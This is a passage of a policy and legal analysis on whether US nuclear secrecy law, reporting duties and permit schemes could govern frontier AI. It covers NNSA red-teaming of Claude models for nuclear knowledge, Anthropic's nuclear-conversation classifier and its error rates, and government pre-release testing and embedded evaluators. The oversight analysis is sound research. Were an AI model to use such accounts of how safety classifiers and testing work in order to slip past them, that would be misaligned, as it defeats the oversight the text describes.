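Separating the secret part of a model would also be hard. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret. But training spreads each piece of knowledge across many weights that also serve other purposes, and researchers cannot yet reliably isolate the weights involved. A decision that some weights were Restricted Data would therefore probably affect the whole model.

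Their distinction between open and closed models is also problematic because a filter can keep a secret from reaching customers without removing it from the weights. If weights that incorporate a secret are Restricted Data, they are Restricted Data on a company's private servers too. The filter is better understood as evidence that the company has not disclosed the secret.

The timing of review matters most for open models, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Yet the Act does not require developers to show the government the weights before releasing them.

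### The weight of one district court ruling

Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, but they still see a "high chance" of liability for a model that puts together secret information from public sources. A single preliminary decision cannot support that much confidence. The Energy Department has long held that the Act covers private work, but this view would now help the government less, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges should interpret unclear statutes without deferring to an agency.

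Warren also had a finished manuscript, so he could identify the passages to forbid. A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, but a judge cannot list the secret answers a model might give to questions nobody has asked yet. The judge could order the company to withdraw the model, but this would also stop a great deal of lawful use.

### Whether federal law displaces state rules

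Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act could block some state laws on AI. Under field preemption, states cannot regulate a subject that federal law fully occupies. Their example is SB-1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties caused with the help of their models, including through nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it. Because the Act has no clause preserving state law (a savings clause), they think the federal government may already have exclusive authority over the risks of nuclear information.

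The Act's history gives this some support. De La Bruyère (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies in 1954 but kept it under central federal oversight. But the claim about the savings clause is too broad. Section 274(k), which Congress added in 1959, preserves the states' authority to regulate nuclear activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court also held that federal law did not block a jury's $10 million punitive damages award over plutonium contamination, even though only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety.

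*Silkwood* suggests that a state could still make a developer pay damages after a disaster. A state rule on which nuclear facts a chatbot may disclose would be easier to challenge, because it would cover the same subject as the federal secrecy provisions. Neither conclusion affects state rules on biological or chemical weapons, which the Act does not cover. Congress has separately considered explicitly displacing state AI laws. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the House passed a broad moratorium in May 2025 that was dropped from the final bill, and Republicans tried again that November.

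### Why testing needs the government

A developer that wants to obey the Act has the same problem as the physicist working alone. Its staff can ask a model about weapon design, but without security clearances they cannot tell whether a confident answer is wrong, harmless or secret.

OpenAI ran into this limit when it tested GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. It gave the model two sets of multiple-choice questions, 309 in all, written by a nuclear engineer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the company used no classified information or Restricted Data, which made it harder to assess some steps in weapons development. OpenAI believed that the model could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but said that a comprehensive test would require the Energy Department's involvement. It added that a weapon needs fissile material, which is expensive, tightly controlled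 and hard to produce in secret.

To question an AI model, weapons experts need a copy of it inside a secure government system, because their questions may themselves be secret. Typing them into a public chatbot through an ordinary account would disclose them to the company that runs it.

In April 2024, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, began testing whether the company's models would share sensitive nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* describes the tests as red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. The tests started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.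 It did not publish the findings because they were sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet to the public before the tests began, so the NNSA could no longer keep it off the market. In October 2024 President Biden tried to make the testing more systematic. His *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* told the NNSA to seek, within 120 days, the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks. The NNSA also had to maintain systems for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data.

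Private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but Zhang and Henderson worry about developers too small to have such a relationship. They want the government to publish thresholds and guidance so that any developer knows when and how to ask for a test. This would be particularly useful to a company about to release open weights.

### The nuclear classifier

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a tool to detect dangerous conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says the agency gave the company a list of indicators for distinguishing possible weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials prepared the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's staff. The NNSA's task was easier than the NSA's with cryptographers, because an indicator can describe a suspicious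 line of questioning without containing the answer.

Anthropic used the list to make a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels e-mail. The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

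In the published results, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twelve chance of flagging none in a sample of that size.

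Even a low false-alarm rate matters because real users rarely ask for help with a bomb. Suppose one in every thousand conversations about nuclear subjects is dangerous, and the classifier catches about 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag nearly 1,000.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's launch on 21 August 2025. When Anthropic used it on a portion of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic corrected these false alarms with a second program, which had more context because it summarised flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not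 know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice, but gave no error rates for real conversations.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She called Anthropic's promise "security theater". In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good objection to the concern that Claude will repeat a secret document, but it does not address whether a model could combine public facts or derive a result, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did without any secrets. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published evidence that Claude can do this, so outsiders cannot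 tell how much danger the classifier removes.

Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and adoption is voluntary. A developer of open models would gain little from it, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the classifier.

### The dispute of 2026

The testing depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government. These broke down in a dispute unrelated to the testing, when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*, 2026). At the time, Claude was available throughout the Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons (Axios, *These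 federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026).

Agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of it (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The spokesperson's statement did not exempt testing a model for danger, though such testing may not count as use. A regulator with a legal right to inspect would not have lost its access merely because the military and the company disagreed about a contract.

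The NNSA has authorised its first cloud system for secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The system is for the government's own scientific work with AI, but similar facilities would make it easier to test commercial models against real secrets. Brandon Williams, the agency's head, admitted that industry now invests far more in AI than the government does, and said the "U.S. government can no longer set the pace".

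### How much the state learns

The NNSA can use these tests to learn whether a model gives correct and dangerous answers about nuclear weapons. Few other bodies could find this out, because the agency's experts already know the right answers. That knowledge also gives the government something to offer a developer, as it did in 1960, when companies wanted the Atomic Energy Commission's centrifuge data.

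The tests cover only the models that a company supplies, and they do not necessarily reveal how it trained them or what it is building next. Anthropic's account of the classifier does not mention routine reports to the government on what users ask. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, said that the NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic may not know exactly which answers caused concern.

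The Atomic Energy Act does not entitle officials to examine a model on the grounds that it can write computer viruses or help with biological weapons. These dangers also need their own tests, because a model could fail every question about bomb design and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, which the NNSA's nuclear tests would not reveal. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by August 2026 the NSA had a key role in a broader voluntary programme for testing models, although the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

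## Which parts of nuclear secrecy law could be enacted for frontier AI

Congress could write a new law for the AI dangers that the Atomic Energy Act leaves out, and it would not have to copy the whole Act. The nuclear system combined three rules that can work separately: information became secret as soon as it existed, inventors had to report certain discoveries, and companies needed permits with security conditions.

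Government tests cover finished models. These three rules could also cover the methods used to train them, which are often called algorithmic insights or algorithmic secrets. A new method can let a company train a more capable model, or train the same model with less computing power.

### The argument over classifying research

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher make a detailed legal case for secrecy in *Governing AI R&D*. Under their plan, Congress would let an agency classify sensitive AI research even if the government had not paid for it. Researchers could publish this research only after the agency declassified it. Mark and Scher call the policy sound, though they do not argue that it should take priority over other policies.

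*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such a halt. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues explain that continued research would make these limits ineffective, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval.

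The arithmetic is right, but it supports secrecy mainly as part of a wider ban on training. *Governing AI R&D* also aims to keep methods from criminals and rival countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the born secret doctrine and the Invention Secrecy Act among the precedents worth studying for that purpose. It also notes that companies increasingly choose not to publish their methods for commercial reasons.

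Support for pacing AI research is much wider than support for classifying it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, proposing to give the government and the public more visibility into this research. They also warned against creating a regulatory system likely to be misused.

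Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Mark and Scher themselves concede an important difference. Someone who understands how a bomb works still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, while AI development has much lower physical barriers. They conclude that AI needs a strong classification system, but the same difference is a reason to expect less from secrecy, since the scarcity of bomb material may explain much of the success they credit to the Atomic Energy Act.

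Secrecy also gives power to the people who administer it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects the state to tighten its hold on frontier AI, but he fears that this will leave the technology with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Zhang and Henderson believe the Act already covers some models, but wonder whether governments should focus on harmful uses instead of restricting information.

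### A draft definition and one training method

The 1954 Act defines its subject by physical things: atomic weapons, special nuclear material and the energy it produces. A chemist who works on paint can be fairly sure that the Act does not apply to her. AI researchers have no comparable boundary, because the same training method can produce a model that tutors children or one that breaks into computers.

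Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines restricted research as improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities "toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop such systems. It exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, that does not advance general abilities toward superintelligence.

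Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a good test of this wording. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method in February 2024. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. An older method trains a second model to estimate how well the first should do. GRPO saves memory by dropping the second model and comparing several answers to the same question:

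advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right once. The right answer scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right one.

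The draft definition would probably not have covered GRPO in February 2024, when DeepSeek presented it in a paper on mathematics. DeepSeek tested it on a small model, whose score on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. The improvement was useful but hardly a step toward superintelligence, and a lawyer could have called the work research on a specific application.

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported using GRPO on a much larger model, whose accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. That result made the definition look much more likely to cover the method, but the equation had already been public for eleven months. American law would not have stopped DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, from publishing it.

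The definition has the same problem with the transformer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 7.2, which would count as dramatic. But other researchers made that estimate in 2024, seven years after Google's engineers introduced the transformer in a paper on machine translation.

Congress could define the restricted information more broadly, to include every improvement in training general-purpose models. That definition would have covered GRPO immediately, but also papers on cleaning data, reducing rounding errors and saving electricity. Congress could instead list particular techniques, but the list would show foreign laboratories what to study and would omit techniques not yet invented.

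Under the draft treaty, a technical body would interpret and revise the definition. The treaty would also separate "controlled" research, which governments monitor, from "prohibited" research, which they stop. This is more practical, but it gives up much of the idea of secrecy from birth, because an official would have to know about the research and tell researchers where the boundary lies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out ways for organisations to protect their methods but leaves them to decide which deserve protection.

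### The effects of secrecy on research

Working on a classified method normally requires a security clearance, and with few exceptions only American citizens can get one. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers who wrote leading AI papers in 2022 and found that, of those at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some had since become citizens, but a strict clearance rule would still remove many capable people from the research, and some of them might continue it abroad.

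The government could limit the disruption by requiring security clearances only for people who handle the most sensitive methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. But a training method is part of the software that many engineers use every day, so a company would have to divide its work much more strictly than it does now.

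Secrecy would also hide methods from outside researchers who look for flaws in them. A university group cannot test whether a new training method makes models deceptive if it cannot learn how the method works. The companies would still have their own safety staff, but outsiders would have to trust their findings.

Most importantly, a secrecy rule would not give the government any new information. The companies with the most advanced methods already hide them from competitors. If Congress declared those methods secret, a company could comply by continuing to disclose them to no one, including officials. The rule would mostly affect universities and companies that publish their work, and the government can already read that work.

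### Why an agency needs Congress

An agency cannot simply stretch an old law to cover AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, it needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of major economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a plan to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency argued that switching fuels was such a system. The Court held that the phrase did not clearly authorise the plan.

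Mark and Scher are certain that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing, and they find no agency with authority to classify AI research. The Energy Department could hardly claim that the term "atomic weapons" includes AI training methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards but cannot enforce them. Wayne Barrett made a similar argument in 1965 against the Atomic Energy Commission's rule on private data, though he had no Supreme Court doctrine to support him.

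The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a more plausible source of power, because it lets the President direct supplies for national defence and demand information from industry. President Biden used it in October 2023 for an executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs. No one challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Mark and Scher consider the Act too risky a basis for regulation, because its purpose is to secure supplies. Their objection is stronger against a ban on publishing than against a demand for information, which the Act expressly mentions.

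The major questions doctrine also has practical limits. According to the America First Policy Institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it could not provide its most powerful public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign persons. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an export control order shut down the company's frontier models for nineteen days. Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary judicial review, and a company that wants to resume sales may prefer to negotiate, so the doctrine is most useful to a company that can afford to sue and wait.

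Even with a new statute, an agency would normally take months to issue a rule. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a major rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a second review 90 more. At a threefold decline per year, the computing power needed to train a given model would fall by about half in those seven or eight months. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. But public comment would let outside researchers point out that a definition covered their harmless work.

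### Speech and property

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, though perhaps less strongly in commercial than in academic work. A ban on publishing them would then be a prior restraint, and the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher therefore recommend limiting classification to research that threatens such harm.

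Very little AI research would qualify. Before a paper on GRPO could lead to a disaster, someone would have to obtain chips, gather data, train a model and misuse it. Harm that depends on all four steps is difficult to call "immediate", and many laboratories would take the first three for ordinary reasons. A law narrow enough for courts to uphold would therefore probably exclude most of the research its supporters want to restrict.

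The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. *Governing AI R&D* does not discuss this requirement, but the Supreme Court applied it to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in order to sell them. The Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government might owe compensation if it revealed data that it had promised to keep confidential, but not if the company knew when it submitted the data that the government might disclose it.

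A secrecy rule that let an AI company keep using its method would not obviously be a taking of property. The company would have a better claim to compensation if the rule stopped it from using the method or kept most of its engineers away from it. A court would then have to estimate how much the company would have earned from a model it was not free to build. Inventors under patent secrecy orders have had great difficulty proving such losses, and the sums in AI could be far larger.

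### Permits with security conditions

A permit system avoids part of the definition problem because Congress can apply it to an activity without deciding which ideas are dangerous. For example, Congress could require a permit to train a model using more than a stated amount of computing power. It could require permit holders to protect methods and model weights from theft, vet staff, admit inspectors and report test results.

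*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort AI hazards into levels, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026).

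The state would learn more from inspectors than from any secrecy rule, since inspectors could see research while it was under way. But a permit requirement based on computing power would miss much early work. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Clusters that small are practically impossible to find. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a company usually needs a lot of computing power to learn whether a method matters at the frontier. At that point it would need a permit, and inspectors would see the method.

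The threshold would also need regular revision as training became cheaper. If Congress kept it fixed, developers would eventually be able to train dangerous models below it, but if an agency kept lowering it, the system would reach universities and small firms that could not afford the security conditions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some protective measures might take years to prepare and need government support.

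A permit requirement is easier to defend in court than a ban on publication, but it would still need safeguards if AI models count as speech. According to Mark and Scher, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A company that already held a permit could probably demand a hearing before losing it, except in an emergency. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's AI framework a "de facto" licensing system. That framework is unpublished, whereas developers could read the rules in a statute.

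The Atomic Energy Commission could offer nuclear data to companies that accepted its permits. The government has little comparable knowledge about training AI to offer, so Congress would have to make permits compulsory or offer something else, such as help with security.

### What would count as an invention

An AI version of section 151, the duty to report nuclear inventions, would need a different trigger. Researchers at a large company try many small changes to their training methods, most of which fail or matter only in combination. If each change counted as an invention, officials would receive more reports than they could read.

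Congress could apply secrecy rules to a method only once a company has shown that it works at a stated scale, the test the Atomic Energy Commission used for isotope separation in 1972, or has decided to use it in a major training run. If DeepSeek had been an American company, such a rule would have applied to GRPO when the company prepared to train its large model.

A numerical test would help, but a simple one would be easy to evade. Suppose a company had to report any method that halved the computing power needed for a given result. It could make ten improvements that each saved a sixth and report none of them, although together they would cut the computing power about sixfold, nearly as much as the transformer did. The law would have to apply to the total saving since the company's last report. It would also have to cover methods that give a model new abilities without reducing the computing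 power needed for training.

Quarterly reports might work better than a report on each invention. They could describe the main changes in the company's training methods, the total saving from them and any unexpected abilities. The duty to report should fall on the company, because AI systems now do some of the research and there may be no employee who made a given discovery.

Such reports could inform officials much earlier than a test shortly before release would. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes models that companies keep internal for months, though they are much more capable than anything the public can use. Its example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the company did not plan to release for months.

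### Whether reporting avoids the objections

A reporting duty avoids most of the objections to secrecy. Researchers could still publish, so the government would not need to prove immediate harm. Foreign staff could continue their work without clearances. If a definition were badly drawn, a company would have to do some unnecessary paperwork, whereas under a secrecy law a researcher could go to prison.

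Companies could still object that the government was compelling them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and other controversial categories. A requirement to file confidential technical reports is easier to defend, because companies don't have to give their opinions on political subjects. Confidentiality would also address much of the property objection, judging by the *Monsanto* decision.

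A government archive of every leading company's best methods would be hard to keep confidential, because it would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Nuclear companies complained in 1964 that the Atomic Energy Commission did not always keep their information from competitors. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the full details on each company's premises and taking away only a summary.

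The duty would also depend on honest reporting, as section 151 does. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, and several would suit a reporting law. Companies could keep records for inspectors to request, and at least five employees from different divisions could sign statements that the records were complete. The government could pay whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in their cases, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

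Companies might also fear that officials would use the reports to choose which methods to classify, which would give engineers a reason to write down less. Congress could forbid that use, but a later Congress could repeal the ban.

Reporting would let officials learn of dangerous methods, but they would need another power to stop a company from using them. They would also need experts able to judge the reports, and reporting would do nothing about methods published in China. Even so, it is the nuclear rule most worth adapting, because it would give officials information that they lack and that companies have no commercial reason to share.

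### Reporting duties enacted and proposed

The reporting requirements in AI laws and bills mostly concern models and accidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests. It did not specifically require them to describe new methods.

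California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same computing threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models, though a company can assess a model's risks without explaining how it trained the model.

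Congress has also considered federal duties. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). According to De Mooy, the proposal includes transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. Incidents are easier to recognise than important discoveries, but incident reports come only after the danger has appeared.

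The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closer to section 151. Each country would set up a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted research. But the article creating this system sets no deadline for the discoverer to report. The system would also support a ban on research, so reporting a discovery might mean confessing to an offence.

The European Union's AI Act already lets officials learn how models are trained. Since August 2025 it has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 operations, or when they know that it will. Developers must also keep technical documentation of training methods and the reasons for key design choices, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. These rules apply to American companies that sell such models in Europe, so European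 officials can ask an American developer how it trained a model. No federal statute gives American officials the same right.

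## Whether voluntary review could work for frontier AI developers

American officials mostly depend on what AI companies agree to show them, as the NSA depended on cryptographers under its voluntary review of 1981.

In his 1982 account of that scheme, Wallerstein named three unusual features of cryptography that other fields would have to consider, though he did not try to decide whether they could copy the scheme. First, only a few dozen people did the research, most of them working colleagues, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Second, the NSA understood the subject because it used cryptography in its own work. Third, very few papers would have interfered with that work. He thought other areas of science and technology lacked these features, which made it far harder for officials to judge the danger of any one paper.

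### Applying the conditions to AI

AI researchers publish far too many papers for an agency to review each one. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted more than 5,000 in 2025.

The agency would have fewer items to review if it tested models instead. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and only six signed the White House accord of September 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers, tried a new chemistry test on roughly 30 frontier models. A well-staffed agency could probably examine that many in a year, although testing a model takes longer than reading a paper and a company may change the model afterwards.

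The people who build frontier AI models mostly work for companies that compete with each other. A cryptographer who waited a few weeks for the NSA's comments lost little, because journals were slow anyway. An AI company that holds back a model for a month may lose customers to a rival that did not wait. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also compete with these companies, and an American voluntary scheme would not cover them.

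The NSA is still the closest thing to a technically competent reviewer, at least for cyberattacks. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the agency's director decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The NSA breaks into foreign systems itself, so its staff should recognise a dangerous tool. Their experience is less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

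The Commerce Department's testing centre covers more subjects but is much weaker. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, when "Super Intelligence", the President's preferred term, replaced "AI" in its name. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research.

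Even a well-funded centre would lack settled methods for testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result. An agent that books the right flight passes, even if it made a serious mistake along the way. The centre has some outside help, including a chemistry test from Scale AI. Model developers have not seen the test's 600 questions, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass.

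Difficult cases are also more common in AI. While the NSA had concerns about two of the first 46 cryptography papers, in June 2026 the government restricted the newest models of two leading developers within two weeks. After the export order against Anthropic, the government persuaded OpenAI to limit the 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI received approval for a broad launch in early July.

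The high share of difficult cases is partly deliberate, because the June order applies only to models that score above a danger threshold. But it also means that officials and companies will often disagree. Reviewers told most cryptographers that their papers were harmless, so the cryptographers had no reason to object. A developer whose model can find weaknesses in banking software is more likely to be told to wait while the banks fix them.

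### The bird flu papers

A dispute over influenza research shows how a voluntary request can fail when officials make it late and the field is large and international. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

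The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of mostly outside experts, to read the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services passed this recommendation to the authors and journals, who did not have to follow it. The journals were willing to consider withholding the details if the government created a way to give them to scientists and health officials who needed them.

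Nobody managed to create a system for sharing the details only with selected people. Laboratories in many countries studied influenza, and officials would have had to decide who should receive the details and then trust every recipient to keep them secret. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full. Both teams revised and clarified their manuscripts, and at the end of March the advisory board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he received in April. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

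The field clearly lacked two of the features Wallerstein had described. It had far more researchers than cryptography had in 1981, and the reviewers were part-time advisers who had no agency of their own working on the virus. Dangerous papers may have been as rare as in cryptography, but nobody read enough of the field's papers to know.

The board also saw the work only after the teams had created the viruses, so even a successful request would not have reduced the risk of a laboratory accident. Researchers addressed that risk separately in January 2012, when 39 of them announced a voluntary pause in such experiments, which lasted a year. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to look for risky projects among the research they funded, which moved the review from the finished paper to the experiment.

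### Testing before release

Frontier AI developers have made several agreements that resemble the NSA's scheme. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after their release. By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit new models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The centre's staff test the models and tell the companies what they find. The centre cannot delay a release, so a company that disagrees with the findings can go ahead.

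Britain's AI Security Institute works in a similar way. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the institute such access. The institute later tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, some of them jointly with its American counterpart. It is not a regulator, and developers may ignore its advice.

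President Trump's June order adds a more detailed procedure. A developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Officials and the company then choose which partners receive it early, so that operators of important systems can repair weaknesses first. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

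The White House finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, notes that the White House also withheld the testing measures and the date when companies would start using them. Conner points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its early access even though its agreements with the companies have not changed.

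Under the 1981 procedure, a dissatisfied author could take the matter to a five-member committee. The published order includes no such step. The secret framework may include one, but a small developer cannot read about it when deciding whether to take part.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

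An embedded evaluator does not have to wait for a company to submit anything. She could see a model during training, attend meetings where staff discuss a worrying result, and notice a test the company did not plan to report. She would see more than CAISI's staff, who examine a model when the company decides it is ready. But the company chooses the evaluator, and the Associated Press notes that companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. The pledges give evaluators no power to stop a project, and it is unclear what they may tell the government.

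On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump at the White House. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to run them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to supervise the work. The company would submit its models and controls to auditors it had hired, and disputes would go to its own board.

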